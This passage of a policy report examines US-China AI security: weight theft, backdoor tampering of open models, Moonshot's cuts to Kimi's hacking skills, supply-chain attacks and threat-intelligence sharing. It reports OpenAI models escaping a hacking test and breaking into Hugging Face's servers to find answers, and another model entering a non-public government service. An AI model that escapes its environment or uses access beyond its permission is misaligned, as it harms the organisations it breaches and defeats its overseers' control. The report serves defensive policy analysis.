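Theft can still do harm when the lead is short. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a thief started copying 60 days before the public release, there would still be 60 days of cyber lead in the third row's case. A thief who stayed inside the network could take each new model and remain ahead of the open models indefinitely. Keeping the developer's alarm thresholds and unfixed gaps secret would also protect the next model, so this information loses its value more slowly than the weights do.

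Three months may also be long enough to do serious damage. Someone who stole the right model now might repeat Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptographic discoveries while many systems were still vulnerable. A small lead in general ability weakens the case for secrecy about ordinary models, but weakens it much less for models with unusual hacking skills.

### What open developers still have to guard

A developer that publishes its weights still holds them privately before release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's own services for 12 days before the company published the weights, which it had held for longer. A thief who took them early would have had them only a little sooner, but could have spoiled the launch or sold the file to a competitor.

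Open developers also keep much of what they know about training secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Maier (2026) observes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's announcement gives no details of the data or computing power behind the model. For a company that gives away its weights, this knowledge may be its main advantage over competitors, and it is harder to protect than a weight file.

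Customer data needs protection too. Moonshot sells access to its models through apps and an API, so its servers handle the code and documents that customers submit. An intelligence service might want that data more than any model.

The most distinctive risk to an open developer is tampering. An intruder could alter a model before release so that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain bank. Everyone who downloaded the model would get the backdoor, and the developer couldn't recall it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. It adds that a series of people often modify an open model after release, and any of them could insert a backdoor.

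A published fingerprint of the weights file lets users check that they have the developer's version, but it can't reveal changes that someone made before the developer computed the fingerprint. To prevent such changes, the developer has to control who can alter the weights during training and storage.

Some defences against theft also make tampering harder, including signed software, staff vetting and a rule that two people must approve changes. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help, because an intruder can tamper without taking any data out. An open Chinese developer and a closed American one would therefore both benefit from about half of the research on weight security, including work on several of the defences that still work after they are made public.

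### What Chinese commitments cover

Chinese policy recognises these risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 issued in September 2024, lists parameter theft, tampering and backdoors among the dangers to AI systems. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to invest in defences against hackers and insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", which an open developer still has to guard.

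Neither document borrows RAND's security levels or states which attackers the defences should be able to stop. An outsider can't tell from them whether a Chinese developer is aiming for SL2 or SL4. (The Seoul text asks no more of its American signatories, but some of those have since published targets of their own.)

Chinese regulators have since paid attention to open models, though mostly their flaws and misuse. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper report in The Wire China that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A government-affiliated think tank also tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

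### Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking skills

Moonshot has described in unusual detail one way it tried to limit its open model's hacking ability. According to Maier, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, when the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

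It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results alongside those of two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
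|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 and remains a capable tool for attackers. Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. On these figures it succeeded. Without the cuts, Kimi would have overtaken DeepSeek's model on this test and given attackers something better than they could already download.

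Moonshot could publish all this because the safeguard doesn't depend on secrecy. An attacker who reads that Moonshot removed hacking data learns little more than they would from using the model for a few hours. The attacker could try to restore the skill with further training, and Casper and colleagues accept that enough training can undo any safeguard. Filtering can still make this slow and expensive. It has worked fairly well when developers removed most of the data on a scientific field, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but one attempt with gpt-oss failed. Nobody yet knows how well it works for hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming and defence.

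Other developers can use the comparison to decide whether the same cuts are worth making, and China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the cuts in *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The exact list of removed material would help another developer build a filter, but it would also show an attacker what to train on.

The safeguard also gives Moonshot a model to protect. Moonshot hasn't released the weights of the version that solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and a thief who copied them would get the skills missing from the public model without any retraining. An open developer that makes its public models safer in this way needs better weight security than one that publishes everything.

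### Open-weight risk as a subject for cooperation

Loke and Casper argue that the risks of open models are a promising area for cooperation between the United States and China. Anyone can download an open model and test it, so neither side has to trust the other's description or let inspectors into a data centre. Both governments want open models to flourish, and both would face a public backlash if criminals used one to cause a disaster. American media reported that non-state groups' misuse of open-source tools was on the agenda when the two presidents met in Beijing in 2026, though neither government confirmed it.

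Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group that meets regularly to compare concerns and good practice. It could later develop shared standards for high-risk open models. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have already tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards didn't block requests to develop exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Chinese researchers could check that result by repeating the test on the same weights.

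This would avoid the main difficulty with security research, because testing a public model doesn't reveal anyone's alarm settings or unfixed gaps. Such a test can show what a model does when someone asks for an exploit, but it can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor or show what data the developer used. Loke and Casper also warn that either government might use safety standards against the other's companies. The newsletter AXR Lab, which is more pessimistic, argues that even a country willing to share has trouble doing so with one that might not share back, since each believes that a small lead in AI could become permanent.

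### Will Beijing keep its models open?

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. He also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hadn't decided how to balance the two. That month the commerce ministry was reported to be talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign downloads of weights. Under such limits, foreign customers could still have used the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

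The rules the ministry proposed on 16 October were milder. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, but most AI technology would remain free to export, and open-source releases would get simplified licensing. Technology that is already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). American export rules treat published weights in much the same way. The Chinese draft would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data".

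Within days, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi's weights less than two weeks later. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke read the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants to be able to stop such releases, not that it plans to do so now.

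The draft would directly affect AI cyber defence, because it would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find flaws. A Chinese company might then need a licence to give an American hospital a flaw-finding tool, just as an American company may need one to send an attack tool to China.

If Beijing closed its developers' future models, theft would become more valuable. Without the Chinese releases, the best open model on 3 December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. The thief who needed 50 days to copy a compressed model would have had 127 days of general lead left, instead of 43. Chinese developers would also have more weights to guard, with American intelligence agencies among the likely thieves. A joint project on weight security would then look much less like a favour to American companies.

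## How do both countries secure the open-source software they share?

Chinese and American developers guard their unreleased models from each other, but many use the same open-source software to train and run them. One malicious change to that software can expose developers in both countries on the same day. Much of the work to secure it happens in public, and some of the engineers involved work for companies that the US government has blacklisted.

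### The software in common

An engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco might write a training program in PyTorch, spread the work over many machines with Ray, and serve the finished model to customers with vLLM or SGLang. These programs need smaller packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Developers share source code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face. American companies and non-profits run nearly all of these services. PyTorch, Ray and vLLM belong to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit in San Francisco.

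Chinese companies have a growing say in how this software develops. Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) counts more than 250 Chinese organisations that contribute to the PyTorch Foundation's projects. Huawei joined the foundation in 2023. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined at the highest level, which gives each a seat on both the governing board and the technical council.

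The best figures by country come from a study of 114 open-source projects for language models. Chen and Jiang presented it in *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era* for the Chinese open-source alliance Kaiyuanshe. *Global Contributions and Collaborations in Open-Source Software* (2026), an official report by the US National Science Board, covers all kinds of open-source software.

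| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to the 114 language-model projects, 2025 | 37.4% | 18.7% |
| Contributions to the AI agent projects among them | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| New GitHub repositories of every kind, 2024 | 14.4% | Less than 5.6% |

China's share is therefore much larger in AI than in software generally. These figures cover only developers who give a location, about a third of the accounts in the language-model study. Chen and Jiang also put the Chinese share of AI infrastructure and interface work at more than 60 percent. That is hard to reconcile with their total of 18.7 percent, and may be a combined figure for both countries.

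### How one bad package spreads

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises outside code, tools or services that the real targets depend on. Typically the attacker steals a maintainer's login details and publishes an infected version of a trusted package, which users' computers install automatically. The malware then searches those computers for more login details, including ones the attacker can use to infect other packages and repeat the process.

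LiteLLM, a program that lets companies send requests to many developers' models, went through this on 24 March 2026. The attackers had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers used. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the infected versions more than 119,000 times in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and between 40 and 50 percent of them fetched whatever version was newest. (The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated systems often download the same package again and again.)

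Three days later NSFOCUS, a security company with headquarters in Beijing and Santa Clara, published *AI Infrastructure LiteLLM Supply Chain Poisoning Alert* (2026). The alert cited a GitHub discussion and the Python community's public database of flaws. A bank in Shanghai could get the same facts as a bank in New York, without anyone having to decide whether to trust the Shanghai bank with them.

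Similar attacks followed. At the end of April, attackers infected PyTorch Lightning, which simplifies training models in PyTorch (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*). On 11 May, a campaign hit more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including the French developer Mistral's (LiteLLM, 2026, *Security Update*). Defenders can come from rival countries, as an earlier case shows. In January 2025, someone uploaded to PyPI two packages that posed as DeepSeek tools and stole data. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under American sanctions, found them and told PyPI, which removed them.

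### The xz backdoor

xz Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in nearly every version of Linux. From 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan sent the project useful changes, and its overworked maintainer eventually let the account publish new versions. In February 2024 the attacker used this access, without having to steal anyone's login, to publish a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

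A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the infected version had reached mostly test releases of Linux, and distributors withdrew it. If he had found the backdoor a few months later, it might have been on servers in both countries. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the Jia Tan account, and the Chinese-looking name is weak evidence because anyone can choose a name.

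Open code made Freund's investigation possible, but he wasn't reviewing xz for security, and the people who could have reviewed it had missed the backdoor for weeks. Ross Anderson worried about this when he wrote that volunteers might neglect the duller parts of open-source software. Most attackers take a quicker route than persuading a maintainer to give them access. Willison summarises a survey by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda of 18 compromises in 2024 and 2025, in which about ten involved phishing or stolen credentials and only three involved a maintainer handing access to someone who proved untrustworthy.

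### Defences that anyone can use

Engineers have developed several defences in public since then, or extended older ones.

| Defence | What it does | Who runs it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors, a safe format for weights | Keeps executable code out of the weights file | PyTorch Foundation | Harmful changes to the weights themselves |
| Model signing | Shows whether anyone changed a model after its publisher signed it | OpenSSF, a security group within the Linux Foundation | Changes made before signing |
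| Signed packages | Link a package to the source code it came from | PyPI | Malicious source code |
| Reproducible builds | Rebuild a package from its source and compare the results | Google's OSS Rebuild, among others | Malicious source code |
| Component lists | Show which products contain a bad package | Linux Foundation's SPDX project, among others | Packages that nobody knows are bad |
| Funded audits | Pay specialists to look for flaws | Alpha-Omega, also within the Linux Foundation | Projects without funding |

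Older formats for model weights could contain code that ran when a user opened the file. A Safetensors file contains a short description of the model followed by raw numbers, so it has no code to run. Hugging Face created the format and uses it by default. In April 2026 it gave control of the project to the PyTorch Foundation (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). The two lead maintainers still work for Hugging Face, but contributors from any country can now qualify as maintainers.

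Model signing builds on the fingerprints that developers already publish for their weights. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint for every file in the release, lists the fingerprints, and signs the list with a private key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how anyone with the matching public key can check the list. The signature adds proof of who published the model. Without it, an intruder could replace both the weights and the fingerprint, and fool a user who checked only that they matched. Signing works for any model, so Moonshot could sign Kimi without needing anything from an American company.

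Reproducible builds address a weakness that both the xz and LiteLLM attacks exploited. Part of the code that activated the xz backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public source, and the infected LiteLLM versions had no matching source code. In both cases, an independent rebuild would have differed from the released package, but someone would still have had to run it and investigate the difference. By July 2025, Willison had counted about 9,500 packages that Google's project had rebuilt, a small fraction of those in the registries.

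The simplest defence is to wait before installing new versions. PyPI advises developers to set their software to ignore new versions for about three days, which would have kept the infected LiteLLM off their machines. The delay works only if researchers scan new packages as they appear; otherwise the malware would spread later. It also holds back security fixes unless the developer exempts them.

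### Who pays for the security work

American companies lead and fund most of this work. Maruseac and colleagues work for Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, a security company, and every other company they thank for help with model signing is American. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in security grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega, which helps manage the money, also pays for PyPI's two security specialists. According to OpenSSF (2026), Alpha-Omega gave $5.8 million to 14 important projects in 2025 and completed more than 60 audits and other engagements.

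Huawei became a top-level member of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in 2022 and Alibaba Cloud an ordinary one, and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE joined that August, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Announces 13 New Members* (2022). But none of the board members and representatives listed on OpenSSF's site come from a Chinese company.

Chinese companies have much more influence over how PyTorch runs on their chips than over how the wider software supply chain is secured. They may do more for security than this comparison suggests, because an engineer at Huawei can fix a dangerous bug in Linux without their employer being a member of OpenSSF, and nobody has counted such fixes by country. The results of the American grants are free to use, so a Chinese company that doesn't help pay for PyPI's security staff gets the same protection from their work as Google does.

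### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and said that the company had checked its own software packages and found them clean. Tampering could have harmed both countries, because Chinese and American developers publish their models on Hugging Face. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads there, according to Hugging Face (2026).

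Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off when the models escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

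Hugging Face closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. OpenAI restricted access to the prototype and reported the flaws its models had found in another company's software. It also tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed its work somewhat, brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and arranged an assessment by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

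The investigation depended on a Chinese model. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They instead ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. Z.AI is on the American trade blacklist, but its model helped an American company investigate an attack by another American company's models. Z.AI didn't have to agree to anything or see any of the data. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders.

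### Why repair works without trust

If Alibaba fixed a flaw in vLLM, it could keep the fix to itself, but its engineers would then have to add it again to every new version. At a day each time and two releases a month, that would take 24 days of work a year. Sending the fix to the project might take a week, once. American competitors would then get it too, but so would Alibaba's customers and suppliers, whose machines an attacker could otherwise have used to reach Alibaba.

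An open-source project can't send a fix only to friendly countries, because it has to publish the code before anyone can install it. Its maintainers therefore don't have to decide which countries to share the fix with, a choice that makes other security research awkward to share. Recipients can also check the fix themselves. Engineers at a Chinese bank can read a vLLM fix line by line, whoever wrote it, whereas the bank has to take the NSA's word for an unnamed weakness in its encryption. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made a similar point about an alert system for AI incidents that Washington proposed in September 2026. He says in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that the system needs an acknowledgement of "shared vulnerabilities" and not strategic trust.

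Fixing flaws publicly works best when both countries run the same code and gain more from fixing a flaw than from keeping it secret. An encryption library that protects model weights in both countries is a good example. One developer's alarm thresholds are a poor candidate, because nobody else uses them and publishing them fixes nothing. Intelligence agencies' incentives also differ from companies', since agencies may gain more if a flaw in a rival's software stays unfixed.

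### Sanctions, separate software and private copies

Contributors can still lose their role in a public project for political reasons. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people from the list of official maintainers, most of them with Russian email addresses. He cited "compliance requirements", and another maintainer later explained that the problem was that their employers were under American sanctions. Those removed could still read and copy the code, but they lost formal responsibility for the parts they had looked after, and some of those parts may have gone without an expert for a while.

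Huawei's engineers have kept contributing because the Entity List restricts exports to a company and the export rules exempt published code. The stricter sanctions that affected the Russian contributors forbid most dealings with a listed company. If the US imposed those sanctions on Huawei, Linux and PyTorch could lose the company's engineers in the same way.

That possibility gives Beijing a good reason to want software of its own. Huawei has an alternative to PyTorch called MindSpore, and China has its own code-sharing site, Gitee. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Chinese developers are also adopting more Chinese chips. Separate software would limit the damage from the next infected package, because it wouldn't reach everyone. But a fix made in one country might take months to reach similar code in the other, or never reach it.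 So far Huawei is supporting both MindSpore and PyTorch, and it has made its Ascend chips work with PyTorch through the public project.

Companies in either country can also use shared software without contributing to it, since many of the licences let them change their own copies and keep the changes private. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, the work is spread unevenly. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examined who had added support for new models and found that the core team did 34 percent of this work and volunteers of unknown affiliation another 30 percent. Only seven companies had contributed, and Tencent was the only Chinese one, although Chinese developers had released 16 of the new models in six months. These figures cover features, not security fixes, but the same few people have to handle both.

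### Is this cooperation?

Engineers from Huawei, Alibaba and American companies cooperate at the PyTorch Foundation, where they agree on designs, review one another's code and sit on the same committees. The security work is less cooperative, because Americans pay for most of the organised effort and Chinese companies mostly use the results. Neither government has made any agreement about this work, and either could end much of it with a sanctions order or an export rule.

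The two countries' work on open-source software is more accurately described as shared maintenance. It works regardless of either side's intentions, which is probably why it has survived the blacklisting of Huawei and Z.AI. It also helps protect model weights, because the servers that hold both countries' secret models mostly run Linux, and fixing a flaw in Linux removes one way to steal them.

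## Can rivals share intelligence about criminals who misuse AI?

Fixing a flaw in Linux stops anyone from exploiting it but doesn't identify the people who tried, so defenders also need threat intelligence about who is attacking and how. Criminals who use AI models attack companies in both the United States and China, so each country holds information that could help the other. But sharing intelligence about a criminal often reveals how the sender found them.

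### What threat intelligence reveals about the sender

Suppose an American AI developer discovers that a gang has used its model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developer could pass on several kinds of information.

| Kind | Example | How another defender could use it | What it reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical traces | The gang's network addresses | Block them immediately | Which traces the sender records |
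| Methods | The gang splits the work into requests that look harmless | Search for the same pattern elsewhere | Which patterns its monitoring recognises |
| Victims | Hospitals the gang has entered | Warn them | How much of the operation the sender can see |
| Suspects | A name and a bank account | Ask the police to make an arrest | Possibly an informant or intercepted messages |

Technical traces are the safest to share, but they go out of date fastest, because a gang can change its network address in minutes. Changing its methods takes much longer, so information about methods is more useful to other defenders. However, it also lets a rival learn more about the sender's monitoring.

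Even a simple list of traces can reveal what the developer failed to detect. If the gang used 20 accounts through four proxy services and the developer's list contains 15 accounts from only three of them, anyone who knows about all 20 can infer that the fourth service hid the other five. A foreign intelligence service that used the same proxies to steal from the developer would learn which one to keep using.

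Defenders limit onward sharing with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by an international association of incident-response teams:

- Red information is only for the individuals who receive it.
- Amber information may go to others in the recipient's organisation and to its clients, if they need it. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- Green information may circulate among defenders but not in public.
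- Clear information may go to anyone.

The labels have no legal force. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and an American court can secretly order a company to give data to an intelligence agency. A sender in either country therefore has to assume that if it sends a red warning to a company in the other, that company's government could obtain it. Information labelled clear avoids this problem because the sender has accepted that anyone may read it, as the American agencies did with their distillation advisory.

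### Reports from AI developers

Developers already publish a lot about misuse. OpenAI has issued reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November 2025, Google reported on experimental malware that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that security software wouldn't recognise it.

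A Chinese hospital can read these reports as easily as an American hospital can. The reports mostly describe methods, while the traces that a security team could search for often go to selected partners. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic's report on the suspected Chinese state campaign of 2025 for leaving such traces out. Publishing them would have helped the researchers check Anthropic's account, but would also have shown the attackers what Anthropic had noticed.

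Sharing intelligence privately can achieve more. In early 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that were using its model to translate and write messages for a romance scam. It shared what it knew with Meta, which linked the activity to a new scam compound in Cambodia. OpenAI could see the scammers' requests to its model, and Meta could see what they did on its social networks.

The main body for sharing such intelligence among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its six members, all American companies and by then including Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about threats and flaws.

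Developers in both countries could in principle police their own services and warn each other without involving officials. But American developers accuse several of the likely Chinese participants of distilling their models, and a report on suspicious accounts might help a distiller avoid detection. The exchange would also be uneven, because Anthropic can see what customers ask Claude to do, while Moonshot can't see how people use downloaded copies of Kimi. Moonshot could report misuse of its own online service, but perhaps not the cases that worry Americans most.

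### Police cooperation and the UN convention

The United States and China have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2001, though they have no extradition treaty. Both belong to Interpol, which passes messages between national police forces and circulates requests to find and arrest suspects. Fraud is the most promising area for cooperation because scam centres in Southeast Asia steal from people in both countries. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), President Xi said in November that cooperation against telecoms and online fraud had "yielded positive results". Xinhua cites no specific cases and doesn't connect this work with AI.

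One fraud case shows how rival states can pursue the same suspect and still end up in a dispute. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born head of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running scam centres that used forced labour. They also moved to seize about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The company denied wrongdoing. The next month, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center suggested that American state hackers had stolen the same bitcoin in 2020. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. The United States and China both considered him a suspect, but an American request for help tracing the money would have raised the question of how Washington obtained it.

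The UN Convention against Cybercrime could give the two countries a common legal basis. About 70 states, including China, Russia and Britain, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign in Hanoi. It belongs to an older European treaty on cybercrime, which China has never joined. The UN convention takes effect after 40 states ratify it. It requires members to criminalise acts such as breaking into computers, whether or not the offender uses AI, and to keep a contact point available at all hours for urgent requests.

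Human rights groups object that the convention covers far more than hacking. Members can request electronic evidence about any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries this includes criticising the government or having a same-sex relationship. A state may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, but the request may disguise that purpose. Security researchers also fear prosecution, because the convention doesn't clearly protect people who look for security flaws in good faith.

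### The government talks of 2026

AI was reportedly on the agenda at the presidents' Beijing summit in May 2026. By early September, China was referring to the intergovernmental dialogue the two presidents had agreed to.

A reported near miss may have made the subject more urgent. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report of 18 September about an American military analyst who used a chatbot that spring. The chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected its conclusion. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the incident to the talks that followed.

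On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's Ministry of Commerce called the meeting the first AI dialogue and said it took place within the trade talks, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Economic officials led both sides, although the incidents under discussion were security matters.

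The presidents approved a dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical and don't define an incident. The White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026".

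On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next session, in Shenzhen, to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep humans in charge. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his hope that the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

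It is unclear whether that session took place. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and did discuss AI. Xi called for closer coordination on its safety risks, according to Xinhua. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

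None of these accounts of Shenzhen mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. The agreement on military decisions is important, but it doesn't help a bank or hospital that criminals are attacking. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Which incidents count, and who answers?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what the recipient should do. The Huxiu commentary adds that China hadn't clearly said who would take the calls. It also raises the unresolved question of whether one side alone could decide that an incident seriously threatened national security.

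Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, a description that fits accidents better than crimes.

| Incident | Does it fit Bessent's description? |
|---|---|
| An American model escapes a test and enters a Chinese company's network | Yes, if the damage is serious enough |
| A gang uses an American developer's service to attack Chinese hospitals | Probably, if the channel covers misuse as well as accidents |
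| A gang uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack American banks | Perhaps, but China may not know about it |
| A gang steals the weights of an unreleased American model | Unclear, especially before anyone uses the copy |

The first case is realistic. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese company instead, the company's investigators would have seen thousands of skilled actions coming from the United States and could reasonably have suspected the NSA. A quick message from Washington might have prevented a crisis. EconoTimes cites a similar concern from Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a technical event could look like an attack.

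Setting the threshold for reporting is harder. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have considered the event too minor to report, while Chinese officials might have wanted to know about any American model inside a government system. The two governments could settle such cases in advance by agreeing on a list of examples.

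### Who is a criminal?

Police cooperation depends on both sides wanting to stop the same people. They often do with fraud, but hacking is harder because some hackers work both for a government and for themselves. In 2020 American prosecutors charged members of the Chinese group APT41 with hacking more than 100 companies, including video game makers that they robbed for profit. One suspect had boasted that his ties to China's Ministry of State Security would protect him. If an American developer had reported the group to Beijing as an ordinary criminal gang, the warning might have reached the people protecting it.

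Choosing a police partner can cause the same problem. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight employees of the hacking contractor i-SOON and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. That ministry runs the national police, so American investigators would ordinarily ask it for help against scammers. Chinese police face a similar difficulty in working with the United States because of the alleged NSA operatives they want over the Asian Winter Games.

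Governments can also describe political opponents as criminals. In 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, on an Interpol notice that China had requested on terrorism charges. Interpol's rules forbid involvement in political matters, and it cancelled the notice within weeks, but Hasan still spent more than three years in detention. An AI developer that gave Chinese police a suspicious user's identity could put a dissident at similar risk, even if the user had broken the developer's rules.

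Asking for help is risky for the investigator too. Suppose the FBI asks Chinese police who owns a phone number. Chinese officials now know that the FBI has the number. If the suspect gave it to only one person, or mentioned it only in an encrypted chat, the officials can work out where the FBI got it. The FBI might let the suspect go rather than expose an informant.

These problems mostly concern named suspects. Two governments can share a warning that protects a hospital without agreeing on whether the attacker is a criminal, a soldier or both.

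### The case for a narrow alert

The safest useful message would therefore describe the attack and the remedy but leave out the suspect and how the sender found out. The sender could simply write that criminals are using AI agents to enter hospitals through version 8 of a certain remote-access program, and that hospitals should install version 9. This would reveal little about the source, which could be a victim, a security company, a developer's logs or a spy. If version 9 didn't exist yet, the alert would point attackers to an unfixed flaw, so the sender should tell the program's maker first.

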